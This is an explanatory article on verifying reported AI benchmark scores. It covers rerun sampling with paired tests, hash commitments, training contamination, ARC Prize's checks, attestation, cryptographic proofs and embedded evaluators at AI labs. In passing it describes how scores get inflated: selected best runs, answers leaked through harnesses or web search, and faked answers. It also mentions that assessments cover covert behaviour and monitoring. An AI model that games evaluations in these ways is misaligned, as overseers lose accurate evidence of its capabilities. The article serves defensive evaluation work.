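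The other statistic is a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better two abilities explain the answers than one. In its standard form,

$$LR = 2\,[\,\ell(\hat\theta_u, \hat\theta_v) - \ell(\hat\theta_0, \hat\theta_0)\,]$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability of the applicant's answers, and $\hat\theta_0$ is the single ability that best fits both tests together. At the same 1% risk, the employer rejects the home score if $LR$ exceeds 5.41 and the home estimate is the higher of the two.

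Sanz, Luzardo and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Cheating Methods on Unproctored Internet Tests*, simulated both tests and several alternatives with 91,000 artificial candidates. Each candidate answered 20 English listening questions at home and 10 under supervision. For candidates whose true ability was 0, the tests caught these shares of cheaters:

| Inflation of the home ability | Z-test | Likelihood ratio | Modified likelihood ratio |
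|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 86% | 87% |

Sanz and colleagues recommend the modified test, which corrects for short tests. Its advantage is small, though, and it raised slightly more false alarms on average than the Z-test (1.4% against 1.2%). The main limitation is that ten questions give too little information to detect moderate inflation, whichever statistic the employer uses.

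Detection was much worse among strong candidates. For those with a true ability of 2, the Z-test caught only 7% of inflations of 1.0, because the questions were too easy to distinguish good candidates from excellent ones. A verification test on a benchmark that leading models have nearly mastered would have the same problem.

Another difficulty is that employers usually verify only the people who passed. Some of them passed partly by luck and will tend to do worse the second time, even if they were honest. Every simulated candidate took both tests, so the simulation did not have this problem. An employer who does not adjust for it will reject more than the nominal 1% of honest applicants.

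### Rerunning 50 tasks out of 500

The same approach works for AI systems, and testers can reuse the original tasks because they can reset a model between runs. In an invented example, a submitter reports that an agent solved 80% of 500 tasks. An evaluator picks 50 of the tasks at random and runs the agent on them again. The submitter had reported 40 of the 50 as solved, but the agent solves only 33 in the rerun.

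| | Solved in the rerun | Not solved in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in the report | 31 | 9 |
| Not solved in the report | 2 | 8 |

The evidence of a difference comes from the 11 tasks that only one run solved. If nothing changed between the runs except luck, each of those tasks was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact paired test calculates how often 11 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 2, in either direction:

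$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{11}{0} + \binom{11}{1} + \binom{11}{2}}{2^{11}} = 2 \times \frac{67}{2048} \approx 0.065$$

So this 14-point drop isn't quite significant at the usual 5% level. If the evaluator had rerun 100 tasks and found 18 solved only in the report and 4 only in the rerun, the drop would still be 14 points, but $p$ would be about 0.004.

An evaluator looking only for inflated reports could use a one-sided test, as Guo and Drasgow did. This would halve both p-values, making the first 0.033 and therefore significant. The choice is legitimate if the evaluator made it before seeing the results.

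A rerun of 50 tasks would often miss even a large inflation of the score. If, in the long run, 18% of tasks were solved only in the report and 4% only in the rerun, the score would be inflated by 14 points. The two-sided test would detect this difference slightly less than half the time with 50 tasks and about 80% of the time with 100. If the rates were 11% and 5%, a 6-point inflation, the test would detect it about 10% of the time with 50 tasks and only about 90% of the time even with all 500. Passing a short check is therefore weak evidence that a score is accurate to within a few points.

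Running the 50 tasks several times would help somewhat by averaging out luck in the evaluator's runs. It would not reduce the effect of luck on the submitter's single run or provide any information about the other 450 tasks.

### Choosing the tasks after the submission

The evaluator must choose which tasks to rerun only after the submitter has handed over an answer for every task. If the submitter knew which 50 tasks the evaluator would rerun, it could answer those honestly and get help with the rest. The rerun would then match the report on those 50 tasks while the total remained inflated. A submitter who could revise answers after the choice could also correct the ones to be checked. To prevent this, the submitter can publish a cryptographic hash of its answers before the tasks are chosen. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Drawing the tasks with a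 public source of random numbers also protects the submitter, because the evaluator can't pick the ones it expects the agent to fail.

A random sample will probably include some faked answers, but the evaluator may not recognise them. If a submitter faked 25 of the 500 answers, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 93% of the time, but usually only two or three. That many changed results would look much like ordinary variation between runs, so the evaluator should also read the original transcripts for the tasks whose results changed.

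A rerun can also score lower because the submitter reported its best run. If it picked the best of ten runs on 500 tasks, the reported score would exceed the agent's long-run average by roughly 2 points, even without any help or contamination. That couldn't explain a 14-point drop but might explain a 3-point one. It also makes the paired test misleading, because the test assumes that differences between the two runs are equally likely to go either way, and picking the best run tilts them towards the report. To correct for this, the submitter can declare how many runs it made and provide all of them, so the evaluator can compare averages.

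Training contamination would raise both the unsupervised score and the controlled one, so the evaluator needs new variants of the tasks to detect it. The variants need to differ enough from the originals that a remembered answer no longer works. In a software task, for instance, the fault could be in a different function and need a different fix.

### The order of the checks

A single rerun can differ from the report for several reasons, so it helps to change the conditions in stages. The scores in this table are invented, and each is treated as the result of enough runs to make chance negligible.

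| Step | Score | Possible causes of a change from the previous score |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter's report | 80% | |
| 1. Confirm which model answers | | A different model or version |
| 2. Rerun under the submitter's conditions | 75% | Help from a person, altered results, or a selected best run |
| 3. Rerun under common conditions | 69% | Harness, tools and budget, or answers supplied by the harness or found online |
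| 4. Run fresh tasks under common conditions | 60% | Training contamination, or harder tasks |

The evaluator first checks that the model is the one that produced the reported result, because the later comparisons mean little if it isn't. If a reference copy exists, the evaluator can compare the model's answers with the copy's. For a closed model, the version name in the provider's records may be the only evidence, and the provider may have withdrawn that version since the result was reported.

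In step 2, the evaluator repeats the submitter's conditions so that legitimate differences in harness and budget don't affect the comparison. If the evaluator used a common harness from the start, an honest submitter with better tools could look dishonest. The evaluator should also allow the same internet access as the submitter did, and block it only in step 3.

A score can pass step 2 because the rerun repeats the original problem. Yang and colleagues audited nine agent benchmark setups and confirmed that benchmark material had leaked through the test software in four of them. In three, the leak was still present in the current version. Material can also leak through the web. The team ran 40 searches about 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 35 returned a page linked to the task among the first ten results. Seven led directly to the solution. These searches show that an agent with a search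 tool could find the answers, but they don't show that any agent did.

Step 3 removes leaks of this kind, but it also removes any legitimate advantage the submitter's harness has, so the 6-point drop in the table has at least two possible explanations. Running the submitter's harness on the fresh tasks would help tell them apart. The harness should keep most of its lead there if it is simply better, and lose it if it contains stored answers.

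In step 4, the score falls by 9 points. If comparable models with no exposure to the original tasks lose 4 points on the fresh ones, training contamination could explain the remaining drop of about 5 points. Fresh tasks are the most expensive part of the process, because someone has to write them and confirm that they are solvable. An evaluator with little money might do the first three steps for every submission and reserve the fourth for results that would affect an important decision.

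### Ways to supply control from a distance

Developers rarely hand over the weights of their best models, so an evaluator often can't run the model on its own machines. Several methods can give the evaluator some of the control it lacks.

| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Cost | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test set | The score on unpublished tasks | Leaks over time, flawed tasks | Writing and replacing tasks | The organiser, and the provider that receives the tasks |
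| Submitted container, run by the organiser | What this program scores | Stored answers to public tasks, outside services it calls | Computing and staff time | The organiser |
| Signed log | Nobody has changed the log since signing | Whether the log was true and complete | Very low | Whoever wrote and signed the log |
| Hardware attestation | Which software ran on a protected chip | Training contamination, unreported runs | Special hardware and engineering | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the software |
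| Cryptographic proof | A fixed model gave these outputs | Training contamination, unreported runs | Very high for large models | Hardly anyone for the calculation |
| Embedded evaluator | What the evaluator saw inside the company | Anything outside the agreed access | Skilled staff for months | The evaluator, and the company for complete records |

If the test set is secret, the submitter can neither train on the tasks nor look up the answers. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions secret while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. One of their examples is NIST's test of face-recognition systems, in which NIST withheld the test data from the vendors and often kept it secret even after the evaluation.

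Test questions are harder to keep secret when testing language models than when testing students. As Truong and colleagues note, a student remembers only part of an exam, but a tester who uses a provider's servers sends every question in full, and the provider could store them all. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for errors. The organisation that writes the questions may have a conflict of interest if it sells other services to the developers it ranks.

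A container packages a program with everything it needs to run. If the organiser runs the container on secret tasks, nobody can give hints, and the submitter can't choose the best of several runs. The control is weaker if the container sends requests to a model on someone else's servers, because the secret tasks then leave the organiser's machine and a person at the other end could, in principle, answer them.

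### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize keeps its test tasks secret and runs the tests itself. For its main leaderboard, it tests leading commercial models on a set of tasks called "semi-private" because they are sent to the companies' servers. Each company must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It leaves web search off because a search could put the tasks on the web. It judges its prize competition on a separate private set that only a few trusted people can access.

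Developers of other systems can post results on a community leaderboard, where ARC Prize verifies only exceptional ones. Verification works as follows:

- The submitter publishes the full solution, not just the model's weights, as a notebook on Kaggle, a data science platform. It must run without manual help in under 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000.
- ARC Prize reviews the code for rule violations, such as recording the secret tasks or contacting unknown services.
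- It swaps in the semi-private tasks and runs the notebook, using its own accounts for any paid services.
- It accepts the new score if the public and semi-private scores are close enough. The permitted difference is 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3.

The differences are wider for the first and third versions because their public and semi-private tasks aren't equally hard. But for ARC-AGI-2, the limit looks too strict. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report, that version was designed to have an even spread of difficulty, and its semi-private set has 120 tasks. If both sets were random draws of 120 equally hard tasks, a system that solves half of such tasks on average would exceed the 3-point limit by chance nearly two thirds of the time. Matching the sets carefully reduces this problem, but scores still vary by chance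 between runs, and ARC Prize uses a single run.

The wider limits would let moderate overfitting to the public tasks pass. This is less of a problem because the verified score comes from the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize also watches whether the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows over time, which could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. The gap can also narrow without a leak, for example when models approach 100% on both sets.

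Early results show why a second set of tasks is useful. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that icecuber, the winner of a 2020 competition, scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. A newer solution by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. The semi-private tasks were probably harder, because three ordinary language models also did worse on them. Claude 3.5, for example, scored 21% on the public tasks and 14% on the semi-private ones.

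How much of icecuber's 22-point drop is unexplained depends on whether harder tasks lower scores by a similar number of points or by a similar proportion. The three language models lost between 3.5 and 7 points. If harder tasks lowered icecuber's score by a similar amount, at least 15 points are unexplained, which suggests heavy tuning to the public tasks. But the models' losses were between a third and almost half of their scores, and a similar proportional loss for icecuber would leave only about 5 to 9 points unexplained.

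The competition has another safeguard against tuning. During the 2025 contest, ARC Prize showed entrants their scores on the semi-private set but decided the winners on the private set, and entrants had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. Adjustments that raised a program's public standing but worked only on the semi-private tasks would therefore not have helped an entrant win.

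This still requires trust in ARC Prize, which accepts donations from AI companies. It discloses its donors and says they have no influence over testing. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about its results. Three outside academics review the testing policy, but not each result.

### Proof of what ran

Signing a log takes little effort and exposes later changes, but a false log can still have a valid signature. Signing works best when a system outside the submitter's control signs the log and also records the start of every run, so that the submitter can't hide unsuccessful runs.

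Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence about where a log or score came from. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the software loaded there and signs it with a key built into the hardware. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published test program. If the hashes match and the chip is secure, the outsider knows which program produced the score.

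In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues proposed running AI audits inside a protected area of a computer. The developer's model and the auditor's questions both go into this area, and the result comes out with a signed statement of what ran. This lets the auditor test the model without seeing it or showing the developer the questions. The researchers built a prototype and tested it on a Llama 3.1 model. The largest models run on many chips at once, which probably makes the same arrangement harder to build for them.

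A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. South and colleagues showed in 2024 how a developer could prove that a model with fixed, secret weights achieved a stated score on a public dataset. The developer commits to the weights by publishing a fingerprint of them, then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights gave those answers to those questions. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so the method isn't yet practical for checking a leading model on a long agent test.

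Both methods prove facts about a calculation, so a score would still get a valid attestation or proof if the model had memorised the benchmark in training, or if the developer ran the test a hundred times and reported only the best result. Customers may also receive a different model from the one tested, unless the provider also attests to the model it serves.

### Evaluators inside the companies

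An evaluator who works inside a company could see some of what these methods miss, including unpublished runs and training data. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House document that includes a voluntary commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

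Anthropic began with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, and that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

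Accenture depends on Anthropic more than METR does. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already ran a joint business group with it, and that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it access to models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which gives a rough idea of how much funding an independent evaluator needs.

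OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's terms are the clearest. As thezvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can say so.

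Several researchers think this falls short of Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes one, Sydney Von Arx, who objects that the assessors have narrow scopes, that they can't read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The criticism seems fair, since an employee wouldn't normally need approval to speak to a colleague. But the right to report a refusal is valuable, because readers can then see where the evidence is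 incomplete.

Control over publication has also been disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

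A METR report from November shows how redaction limits outside checking. In work separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal Anthropic data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on commercial and safety grounds but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

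So far, these programmes may do little to verify published capability scores. OpenAI's four assessments concern alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their subjects as covert behaviour, problems during training, monitoring, and gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Accenture's work for Anthropic includes evaluating models, which could cover capability scores, but the announcement doesn't confirm that it will. An embedded evaluator could check such a score only if the agreement provided the log of every run on the benchmark, the right to repeat a random sample of tasks, and permission to search the training data for the questions.
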